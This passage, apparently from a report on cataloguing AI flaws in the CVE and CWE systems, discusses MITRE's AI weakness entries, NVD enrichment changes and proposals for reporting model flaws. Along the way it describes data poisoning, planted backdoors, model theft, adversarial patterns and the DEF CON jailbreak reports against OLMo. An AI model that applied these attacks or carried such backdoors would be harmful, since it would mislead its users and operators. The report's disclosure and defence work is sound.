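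If the model is choosing between a real package and an invented one that scores 3 points lower, its chance of picking the invented one is 1/(1 + e^(3/T)), where T is the temperature. That is about 12% at a temperature of 1.5, 5% at 1 and one in 3 million at 0.2.

But if the invented package scores 3 points higher, lowering the temperature makes the model almost certain to pick it. The fault is then in what the model learned, and no setting will remove it, so the developer has to retrain the model or have the application check that each package exists and comes from a trusted source. MITRE also recommends this check and warns that a low temperature doesn't eliminate invented names.

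Despite its title, the entry also mentions settings that developers choose during training. Correcting those could mean training the model again.

When MITRE published CWE-1434 in September 2025, it knew of no clear example in CVE. It thinks the weakness may be under-reported, because vulnerability reports tend to focus on the harm and researchers may not be able to see a product's settings. For example, someone who sees a chatbot recommend a malicious package may be unable to find out the chatbot's temperature setting.

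### The groupings and the AI view

MITRE put these four entries in category 1446, "Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology". Category 1447 lists general software weaknesses that appear in products that use or support AI/ML technology. These include path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder, and running a program with more privileges than it needs.

View 1448, MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, groups the two categories for browsing. Developers can use it to learn what to avoid, customers to decide what to ask of their suppliers, and researchers to look for gaps. It contains 17 weaknesses, 13 of which are not specific to AI.

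The boundary between the categories is loose. CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434 are in both, although CWE-1447 is for weaknesses that also appear in many products without AI. CWE-1427, which covers building language model prompts insecurely, can't occur in a product without a language model.

MITRE prohibits labelling a vulnerability as CWE-1446, CWE-1447 or CWE-1448. A label is supposed to identify the mistake, but "specific to AI" identifies only the technology. If an authority labelled the cheque reader's flaw CWE-1446, the developer wouldn't know whether to retrain the model, change a setting or check the output. MITRE has discouraged using categories as labels since 2019, and gives frequent misuse as one reason for the ban.

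MITRE still finds it hard to tell attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses, and the catalogue's notes give two partial reasons. Researchers seldom look for root causes when a technology is new, and there may be too few detailed real cases to reveal patterns. MITRE also observes that many prompt injection flaws look like ordinary injection, except that the harmful text reaches the vulnerable component through a model. It compares them to second-order SQL injection, in which an application stores an attacker's text and later puts it into a database query.

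According to MITRE's *Working Groups (WGs) and Special Interest Groups (SIGs)*, people from both the CWE and CVE communities set up the CWE AI working group to find AI weaknesses that the catalogue doesn't cover adequately. Cisco reports that the group reviews AI-related submissions made through a GitHub repository. A MITRE employee submitted CWE-1434 in June 2024, and it appeared almost 15 months later. But the group wrote CWE-1426 in about a month and published it quickly, intending to add to it, which may be why the entry still needs so many warnings.

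MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced CWE 5.0, which supersedes version 4.20, on 28 October, together with version 4.21 for tools that still need the old data format. Version 5.0 has 956 weaknesses and renames categories "groupings" because people kept confusing categories with classes.

The most useful change in 5.0 for model flaws is that entries can refer to stages of AI development. MITRE had previously filed advice about training under "Build and Compilation", a stage of ordinary software development. CIRCL's *CWE-1427* shows the new wording, listing "AI: Training" among the stages at which the weakness can arise. Developers can now see more easily which mistakes they must correct before the weights are final.

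### How much of the field the entries cover

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) describes eleven ways to deliberately make a machine learning system fail. In 2020, Spring and colleagues considered them candidates for CWE entries. The failure modes are a useful test of the catalogue's coverage because they weren't drawn up to fit it. The table compares them with the AI view in version 4.20 and with entries elsewhere in the catalogue. The matches in the last column are loose.

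| Failure mode | In the AI view | Closest match elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Altering an input to get a wrong answer | CWE-1039 | Not needed |
| Altering a physical object to get a wrong answer | CWE-1039 | Not needed |
| Making a system do a task it wasn't built for | CWE-1427, if it uses a language model | None specific |
| Exploiting ordinary software the system depends on | Several, such as CWE-502 on unsafe loading of data | Many |
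| Recovering features of the training data (model inversion) | Only as a consequence of CWE-1039 | CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information |
| Working out whether a record was in the training data (membership inference) | Only as a consequence of CWE-1039 | CWE-203, observable discrepancy |
| Poisoning the training data | None | CWE-345, insufficient verification of data authenticity |
| Planting a backdoor | None | CWE-912, hidden functionality |
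| Tampering with a model as someone downloads it | None | CWE-494, download of code without integrity check |
| Copying a model through queries | None | CWE-799, improper control of interaction frequency |
| A malicious provider recovering a customer's training data | None | None specific |

The AI view has entries for four of the eleven, mentions two more as consequences, and has nothing specific for the other five. The four include the attacks people most often try on chatbots and image recognition. The gaps mostly concern training data and the model file, where a catalogue of AI weaknesses should have the most to add to the older entries.

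Poisoning shows why attacks don't convert directly into CWE entries. Someone attacked version 2.1 of the cheque reader by slipping starred cheques into its training data. The weakness was that the supplier trained on cheques without verifying where they came from, and a supplier could have that weakness for years before anyone exploited it. CWE-345 covers it in general terms, but an entry written for AI could explain how to check a million labelled images, and that deleting the bad data from storage doesn't remove its effect from a model already trained on it.

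Backdoors are harder to classify. The starred cheque arguably fits CWE-1039, since it is built to make the model recognise the wrong amount. But that entry's advice, to make models less sensitive to small changes, could leave a planted trigger in place. CWE-912 fits the behaviour better, because the model does something that neither its documentation nor ordinary use reveals. To correct the flaw, the supplier needs to know whether the backdoor came from poisoned data or a swapped file, and neither entry includes that information.

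The catalogue also has no AI-specific entry for model theft through queries. CWE-799 covers applications that fail to limit how often someone can interact with them, so it fits an attack that involves a million queries. It fits Proofpoint's case less well, because the main mistake there was showing outsiders detailed scores. CWE-1039 recommends less detailed output, but as a defence against adversarial inputs rather than model theft.

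CWE-1039 is weakest in its treatment of training data leaks. MITRE lists membership inference among the consequences of mishandling altered inputs, but the attack doesn't need an altered input. An attacker can submit a patient's genuine record to a hospital's model and check the confidence score. Many models give higher scores to examples they were trained on, so an unusually high score may reveal that the patient was in the training data. Analysts would therefore disagree about whether CWE-1039 applies, depending on whether they relied on its definition, which excludes the attack, or its list of consequences, which includes it.

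### What a weakness entry leaves out

CVE Records would still be needed even if the set of AI entries were complete. A CWE entry can't be used to identify the affected product or version, alert its users or record that the supplier has fixed the flaw. Some entries include a few CVE IDs as examples, but MITRE chooses these to illustrate the weakness, not to list unsafe products.

CWE-1039 is a general warning to developers that biometric logins can accept crafted inputs, whereas the Windows Hello record, CVE-2025-26644, identifies the flaw in a product people own, such as a computer running Windows 10 version 1809. Amazon's November 2026 record for Kiro Web, a hosted coding service, is more specific still. It gives the start and end dates of the vulnerability and names models with which the attack could work, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

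A new CWE entry on backdoors would therefore tell a bank with version 2.1 of the cheque reader nothing about its own risk, though it might help the supplier's developers a lot before they trained the next version. The analysts who preferred a CWE entry for gradient descent were describing a flaw that wasn't specific to one product, so they lost less by giving up a CVE alert.

### Who attaches the labels

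The numbering authority that publishes a CVE Record can attach a CWE label to it. CISA and NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) also add labels to some records, as CISA did for MD5. Until recently, an authority that left the label out could reasonably expect the NVD to supply one.

That is no longer a safe assumption. On 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) stopped trying to add details to every record in the NVD, a process it calls enrichment. It still lists every record, but marks those outside its priorities as "lowest priority" and doesn't schedule them for immediate enrichment. AlgeriaTech's *What NIST actually changed* gives three groups that still have priority:

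- vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers have already exploited, which NIST aims to enrich within one business day
- vulnerabilities in software that the federal government uses
- vulnerabilities in "critical software", such as products with elevated privileges or control over networks

NIST said submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and its staff couldn't keep up even though they enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year. That number is well under half of the entries published so far in 2026. NIST also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

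NIST's announcement gives severity scores and product lists as examples of enrichment but doesn't discuss CWE labels. Enrichment also includes adding these labels, and Docker expects fewer records to receive them (*compliance*, 2026).

Many model flaws will probably fall outside the priorities. A flaw in Face ID might qualify because federal employees use iPhones. A flaw in the object detector of a burglar alarm made by a small company probably wouldn't, unless attackers were known to have exploited it. If the authority that published the record gave no CWE label, the record might never get one, and anyone counting model flaws by category would miss it.

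NIST will also no longer routinely add its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one. Under this policy, the record of the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw would normally have shown only Microsoft's score, without the NVD's lower one.

Because the NVD supplies fewer labels, the accuracy of those supplied by authorities matters more. On 3 December 2026 IBM published a record for a flaw in its IBM i operating system that lets a user's code run with administrator privileges. IBM labelled it CWE-1427, although the flaw involves an unsafe call to a program library and no language model. IBM probably meant CWE-427, which covers unsafe ways of searching for program files. CISA added a risk assessment to the record within a day but did not correct the label.

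CIRCL lists only 32 records under CWE-1427, so a single wrong label affects about 3% of them. The same error would matter little among thousands of buffer overflows. Users can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record, but someone first has to notice that the record needs it.

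## Proposals for reconciling identifiers with weakness categories

A CVE Record describes a flaw in a particular product, and a CWE entry describes a mistake that many products share, but many model flaws need both kinds of description. Four main proposals address this. One would use CVE and CWE together, another would give CVE IDs only to applications, a third would build separate databases for AI, and a fourth would collect reports of all AI flaws, including those unrelated to security.

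An invented example helps compare the proposals. A supplier sells version 3.1 of a number-plate reader, a trained model that other companies build into their products. One of these products, ParkGate, runs car park barriers and bills the account registered to each plate. A researcher finds that a printed pattern stuck beside the plate makes the model misread it in 80 of 100 trials, so the driver doesn't pay and a stranger may get the bill. The supplier retrains the model on patterned plates and releases version 3.2, which misreads the plate in 5 of 100 trials.

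| Proposal | What it would record | Who would maintain it | What a defender could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE and CWE together | The flaw in version 3.1, with a link to the general weakness | The supplier or another numbering authority for the record, MITRE for the weakness | Find products that contain version 3.1 and replace it |
| CVE IDs for applications only | ParkGate's failure to check the model's readings | ParkGate's supplier | Upgrade ParkGate |
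| Separate AI databases | The model, its data, the attack and possible defences | New AI numbering authorities or volunteers | Study the flaw in detail, if they know to look there |
| Reports of all AI flaws | Any behaviour that breaks the supplier's published claims, with test samples | Suppliers, with an independent panel for disputes | Judge whether the model suits their purpose |

### How to state the test results

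A car that visits the car park 20 times a month would be misread about 16 times with version 3.1 and about once with version 3.2. That is a large improvement, but these estimates are uncertain. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true misreading rate is about 71% to 87% for version 3.1 and 2% to 11% for version 3.2.

The record should also give the ordinary error rate. If version 3.2 misreads one plate in 100 without any pattern, one of the five misreadings may be unrelated to the attack.

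The most important omission would be what the supplier didn't test. The 5% applies to the original pattern, which the researcher designed against version 3.1. A pattern designed against version 3.2 might work much better. A short statement could cover all of this:

*In daylight at five metres, pattern A caused misreadings in 80 of 100 trials with version 3.1 and 5 of 100 with version 3.2. Without the pattern, both versions misread about 1 in 100. We have not tested patterns designed against version 3.2.*

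### Using CVE and CWE together

The general weakness already has an entry, CWE-1039, on recognition systems that mishandle altered inputs. The CVE Program reserves the prefix CVE-1900- for examples, so the record for the plate reader might contain these fields:

| Field | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| CVE ID | CVE-1900-0001 |
| Product | Example Vision Plate Reader (trained model) |
| Affected version | 3.1 |
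| Fixed version | 3.2 |
| Unknown status | 3.0, and customers' altered copies of 3.1 |
| Weakness | CWE-1039 |
| Description | A printed pattern beside a number plate can cause a misreading, followed by the statement of test results |
| Reference | The supplier's advisory, with the test method, photographs and file hashes |

If the flaw becomes public before version 3.2 is ready, the authority can publish the record without a fixed version and add it later. The rules don't require success rates, but a Root can add rules for the authorities it supervises if its Top-Level Root approves and the additions don't conflict with the main rules. A Root could therefore require test results for model flaws without waiting for the CVE Board to change the rules for everyone.

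The "fixed version" field is the hardest to fill in honestly. The pattern still works occasionally in version 3.2, but the supplier can list that version as fixed because CVE counts mitigations as fixes. A scanner that reads only this field will then treat the problem as gone. If the supplier lists 3.2 as affected instead, customers who have upgraded will keep getting an alert they can't act on.

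As a reasonable compromise, the supplier could announce a limit before it retrains, for example that the pattern must succeed less than 10% of the time. The test of version 3.2 does not quite show this, because the true rate could be as high as 11%. If the supplier ran 200 trials and got 10 misreadings, the upper end would fall to about 9%, and it could list 3.2 as fixed with some justification.

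This proposal also needs a way to decide what belongs in the CVE Record and what in CWE. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) distinguishes systematic errors, which a developer can correct by changing the training, from design failures, which all models of a similar type share and better data can't remove. Pattern A seems to exploit a systematic error, because retraining removed most of its effect. If researchers can always find another pattern that works, the model's general susceptibility is a design failure. The CVE Record would cover pattern A, and CWE-1039 would cover the susceptibility.

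CWE would probably need many more entries for this to work well. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a RAND report on generative AI, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) identify 31 classes of vulnerability, whereas MITRE lists only four weaknesses as specific to AI. The classes and the CWE entries may not match one to one, but the difference is large. Alhajjar and colleagues find the greatest overall risk in training data, where CWE's AI entries have some of their largest gaps. They recommend clear criteria for classifying AI weaknesses and integrating them into existing frameworks, and advise treating those that developers can't fully patch as structural risks.

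#### Permanently open entries

The most serious objection is that a widely used model might never be free of open CVE IDs. Suppose a researcher designs pattern B, which fools version 3.2 in 60 of 100 trials. The supplier gets another CVE ID and trains version 3.3, and then someone finds pattern C. Customers who have to fix every flaw with a CVE ID would have to keep updating the model for as long as people found new patterns.

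Browsers also keep getting new CVE IDs, and their users manage by installing updates. Each ID for the plate reader would close once retraining had fixed the pattern it describes. The model's general susceptibility to such patterns would stay in CWE, which sets no deadline for customers. This argument is good as long as authorities refuse to assign an ID for the bare claim that some pattern will always fool the model. It is weaker if the supplier stops retraining the model, though abandoned software has the same problem.

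#### The cost to numbering authorities

Many numbering authorities already have more work than they can handle. In a survey at the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, some participants described tenfold increases in vulnerability reports, along with backlogs and burnout. They said that AI tools save time on drafting and analysis, but not enough to make up for the extra reports.

A model flaw may take more work to check than an ordinary bug, because one successful attempt is weak evidence of the success rate. Choosing the CWE label also takes time. At the forum, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research showing that language models are better at recognising vulnerable code than at picking the specific CWE entry. An authority probably can't use a model for labelling without checking its work.

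Authorities don't have to repeat the tests, since the rules require only reasonable evidence. They could require the researcher to supply photographs and results, then check a sample. One record for the model may also take less work than separate records for each application. If 20 applications contain version 3.1 of the model, an authority can warn all their suppliers with a single ID, while numbering only applications could require 20.

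#### Palo Alto Networks' call for entries on malicious models

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) also favours using existing systems, which it considers the fastest way to get new AI standards accepted. The company, a security vendor, wants a catalogue that covers harmful artefacts such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. It says the CVE Program excludes these because the program has focused on vulnerabilities, not malicious components.

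CVE rules allow an ID for a legitimate model that an attacker has modified, but not for a model built from scratch to deceive its users, and perhaps not for a poisoned dataset that nobody has used to train a model yet.

The Palo Alto Networks post supports extending CVE but doesn't propose assignment rules or a record format. It also doesn't explain how authorities would avoid having to assign an identifier to every malicious file. As a security vendor, the company has an interest in a wider catalogue, since its customers would have more threats to look for. But a wider catalogue would also benefit organizations that have installed a backdoored model, such as a bank or car park.

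### CVE IDs for applications only

NVIDIA wants CVE IDs to go to the software around a model, because it thinks that software is where security controls usually fail. O'Lincoln (2025), in *Models and Systems*, a conference talk, also distinguishes between vulnerabilities in models and those in the systems that use them. Under this approach, the record would be about ParkGate:

| Field | Draft entry |
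|---|---|
| CVE ID | CVE-1900-0002 |
| Product | ParkGate |
| Affected version | 7.0 |
| Fixed version | 7.1 |
| Weakness | CWE-1039 |
| Description | ParkGate opens the barrier on the basis of one plate reading, so a driver with a misread plate can leave without paying |
| Fix | Version 7.1 calls an attendant if the plate at the exit doesn't match a car that entered |
| Remaining risk | The check fails if the model misreads the plate in the same way at the entrance and the exit |

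The car park can install this fix even if nobody retrains the model. Version 3.1 would still misread 80 of 100 patterned plates, but ParkGate would stop many of those drivers at the exit. The supplier should therefore test complete visits and report how often a driver gets out without paying. The model's 80% misread rate would exaggerate the risk to ParkGate's customers, though it would be useful background.

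This proposal is the closest of the four to current practice for prompt injection, where GitLab, Salesforce and Amazon have assigned CVE IDs to flaws in their applications. But even a named application may not get an ID for a flaw in how its model classifies inputs. In 2019 CERT/CC published a vulnerability note about a way to bypass the malware detection in Cylance's antivirus products. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee report in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) that the bypass didn't receive a CVE ID.

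The main objection is that other users of the model would get no warning. A toll road operator whose cameras use version 3.1 of the model has no reason to read a record about ParkGate, and its supplier may not know about pattern A. Someone would have to discover and report the same problem separately for each application.

A supporter could reply that the model's supplier knows its customers and can write to them directly, and that some of them may not be vulnerable. For example, a toll road that also identifies cars by electronic tag might never rely on the plate alone, so an alert about version 3.1 would waste the operator's time. Cattell and Ghosh similarly point out that an application's design can make prompt injection harmless, while a buffer overflow in a C program is consistently a concern.

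Relying on the supplier to warn users directly works fairly well for a model sold under contract. It fails for a free download, because the supplier doesn't know who has a copy. In that case, a CVE ID for the model would be a more reliable warning, and each application's supplier could still explain whether its own product is vulnerable.

### Separate databases for AI

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) argues that CVE and CWE are too closely tied to static flaws in code. It proposes an Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Database (AIVD) with its own AI-CVE IDs, AI-CWE categories and numbering authorities. An AI bill of materials would supply details about each model, such as its architecture, training data and intended use.

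Their format has 15 fields. For the plate reader, the main ones might look like this:

| Field | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| AI-CVE ID | 1900-0001 |
| Model details | Plate Reader 3.1, a neural network trained on photographs of number plates |
| Weakness type | AI-CWE-100, inadequate input filtering |
| Root cause | The training data contained no patterned plates |
| Affected products | Plate Reader 3.1 and ParkGate 7.0 |
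| Exploitability | Needs a printed pattern, which caused misreadings in 80 of 100 trials |
| Mitigation | Retrained version 3.2, with 5 misreadings in 100 trials, or an attendant at the exit |
| Severity | Depends on what the application does with a reading |
| Status | Mitigated for pattern A |

This record would help an engineer more than a typical CVE Record does because it includes the cause and covers the model and the application together. It has no dedicated field for a success rate, so the two test results appear under different headings.

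A sample record from Fazelnia and colleagues shows how difficult the format is to use well. It covers machine learning services from Google and Amazon and describes a membership inference attack, which reveals whether someone's data was in a model's training set. The status is "Resolved with defensive techniques", but the record omits the attack's success rate before and after those defences and whether each company adopted them. The CVE rules would normally require separate IDs for the two services unless they shared vulnerable code.

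The sample has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, even though Fazelnia and colleagues say that scoring AI vulnerabilities is still an open problem. They suggest reassessing scores whenever a model's behaviour changes significantly. This makes sense for a model that keeps learning, but someone would have to pay for the repeated tests, and the proposal doesn't specify how often to run them.

The AI-CWE categories also overlap with CWE. Fazelnia and colleagues say AI has no equivalent of CWE. Their sample category, AI-CWE-100, covers systems that fail to filter out carefully altered inputs, but CWE-1039 had covered much the same weakness since 2018.

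The AIVD is still a proposal, but the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) exists. The non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance runs AVID, which covers ethics and performance as well as security. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) found 40 public vulnerability entries in it, 13 numbered for 2022 and 27 for 2023. AVID has a form for new reports, so it may still be active, but it can't serve as a warning system for current products with no visible vulnerability entries after 2023.

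AVID would suit the plate reader in one respect, because it allows several reports for a single vulnerability. One entry could describe the pattern attack, with separate reports for the tests of versions 3.1 and 3.2. If another company found that the pattern fooled its own model, it could add a third report.

#### Duplicate records

The strongest objection to separate databases is that the same flaw would have several records, and those records would soon differ. The supplier might list version 3.2 as the fix in the CVE Record but forget to update the AI-CVE entry, so a customer who checked only the AI-CVE entry would think there was no fix. Security teams would also have to search more places, and scanners and government rules would still rely mainly on CVE IDs.

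The usual reply is that an AI database can hold information that doesn't fit into CVE, including flaws that don't qualify for a CVE ID. The AI database and CVE can link to each other. The CVE Program's rules discourage putting other schemes' identifiers in a record's description but allow them in its references.

Using both databases works if they serve different purposes. The CVE Record could be the authoritative source for affected and fixed versions, while AVID stored the test images and training details. A complete second set of IDs, categories and numbering authorities would be much harder to justify, because it would repeat most of the work for flaws that already qualify for CVE.

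### Reporting flaws beyond security

Suppose the plate reader often misreads motorcycle plates because few of its training photographs included them. Riders get the wrong bills, but nobody is attacking the system, so the flaw is unlikely to qualify for a CVE ID.

Cattell and colleagues propose a process called coordinated flaw disclosure that would include such problems. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's intent and scope, both of which the supplier has to publish in a document called a model card. The intent is what the model is for and how well it should work. The scope sets the model's limits, including known problems that the supplier doesn't expect to solve in the next year.

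Under one proposal, a researcher would submit inputs, the resulting outputs and an argument that they violate the model card. The supplier would first check that the samples support the argument, then decide whether the problem is in scope. It could reject the report or ask for more data. The researcher could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential evidence from the supplier. Accepted flaws would get an entry in a new list, Common Flaws and Exposures (CFE).

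#### The statistical threshold

Cattell and colleagues say that problems with machine learning models "must satisfy statistical validity thresholds", because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. They don't give numerical thresholds, so suppliers or panels would have to choose them.

Suppose the plate reader's model card specifies a maximum error rate of 1 misreading per 100 plates. A single misreading is weak evidence that the model exceeds this rate, because a model with an error rate of exactly 1% would misread at least one plate in 63% of 100-plate tests. It would misread four or more in only about 2% of them. A panel willing to accept a 5% chance of wrongly upholding a complaint could therefore set the threshold at four misreadings per 100 plates. The 80 misreadings with pattern A far exceed that threshold.

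A threshold works only if the sample is unbiased. A model that meets the accuracy stated in its model card would still misread about 100 of 10,000 plates. If a researcher submitted only those 100 photographs, the model would appear to fail every time. The supplier could reject that report by showing that the model meets the stated accuracy on an unbiased sample.

The same problem can affect tests of attacks. A researcher who tries 50 patterns and reports the best result has probably overstated how well that pattern works. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the pattern first and then testing it on new photographs.

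Some failures are unacceptable even once, so Cattell and colleagues allow reports based on a single sample. The supplier or panel would have to judge whether the harm is serious enough for one sample to suffice.

A CFE entry for the plate reader might contain:

| Field | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| System | Plate Reader 3.1 |
| Kind of flaw | Systematic error |
| Claim in the model card | At most 1 misreading per 100 plates, including plates with markings nearby |
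| Evidence | 100 photographs of plates with pattern A, of which the model misread 80 |
| Retest of version 3.2 | 5 misreadings in 100 |
| Status | Open |

The flaw stays open here even though the CVE Record lists version 3.2 as fixed. Five misreadings are above the threshold, and a model that met the error rate in its model card would produce that many only about 0.3% of the time. The supplier could retrain again or change the model card to allow more errors on patterned plates. Customers would then at least know what to expect from the second option, but the supplier could also close the entry without improving the model.

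Cattell and colleagues partly address this by letting the scope expand to common uses the supplier didn't originally list. They would also keep the samples from accepted reports and retest them periodically. Retesting would be useful if version 3.3 read motorcycle plates better but became vulnerable to pattern A again.

#### The trial at DEF CON

The organisers of an event at the DEF CON hacking conference tested the process in August 2024. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants submitted 200 reports about OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and received $7,400 in bounties. The platform recorded every prompt and output, so participants couldn't hide cases where the model behaved well.

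At first, many participants submitted single prompts that had produced a harmful answer. The reviewers wanted evidence of a systematic failure, so they offered $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic flaw. By the end of the first day, they had received so many jailbreaks that they stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer was frustrated by both decisions but went on to earn $2,350, mostly by learning to demonstrate broader failures.

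The reviewers also found that the event's setup was more permissive than they expected. When a separate filter detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo to refuse instead of inserting a refusal itself, which made jailbreaks easier. Many reports reflected this, so retraining OLMo might not have been the best response to them. The model card needs to describe the whole system so that reviewers can identify what to fix.

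#### One report for many recipients

Researchers have since tried to make flaws easier to report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, CERT/CC and AVID. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. A researcher who found a flaw affecting several companies often had to fill in a different form for each.

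FLARE-AI is an open-source form that produces one machine-readable report, which the researcher can download or send to several recipients. The form has six required fields and shows further questions depending on the answers. Longpre and colleagues designed the reports to be compatible with CVE, CWE and AVID. A public demonstration was available in 2026, and several organisations had committed to connect to the system.

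The person who discovered pattern A could use the form to notify the supplier, ParkGate and CERT/CC together, if all three were available as recipients. The form wouldn't assign a CVE ID or settle a dispute about the test results. Longpre and colleagues also leave to future work the flaws that spread from a model to its fine-tuned copies, and they haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more or better reports.

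The case for wider reporting of machine learning flaws cites only two related CVE IDs, but Face ID alone has had three, so the count may understate how much the existing system already covers. The case doesn't depend much on that count, though, because CVE would still exclude flaws such as misread motorcycle plates.

#### Whether anyone can review all the reports

The main objection is that checking reports against an individual model card "doesn't scale", as an organiser of the DEF CON event writes in *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*. A single report may reveal a problem in the model, the card or the test behind one of the card's claims, and each company would have to work out which. McGregor and colleagues likewise compare each review to a small peer review. FLARE-AI could add to the work, because a dozen organisations could each have to assess the same weak report.

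The organiser proposes a shared list of uses and restrictions, each with standard tests. The supplier of the plate reader could tick "reads motorcycle plates" and "resists printed patterns", and run the same tests as its competitors. A researcher who found a gap in a test could report it once, and every supplier that used the test would benefit. The organiser admits this would be an enormous project.

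McGregor and colleagues offer more immediate help. They checked the simplest requirements first and sent most reports back at that stage. They also recommend filtering submissions by the researcher's record. For the plate reader, a program could confirm the misreadings with little effort by rerunning the 100 photographs before a person looked at the report. Someone would still have to judge whether the sample was fair and whether the model card covered patterned plates.
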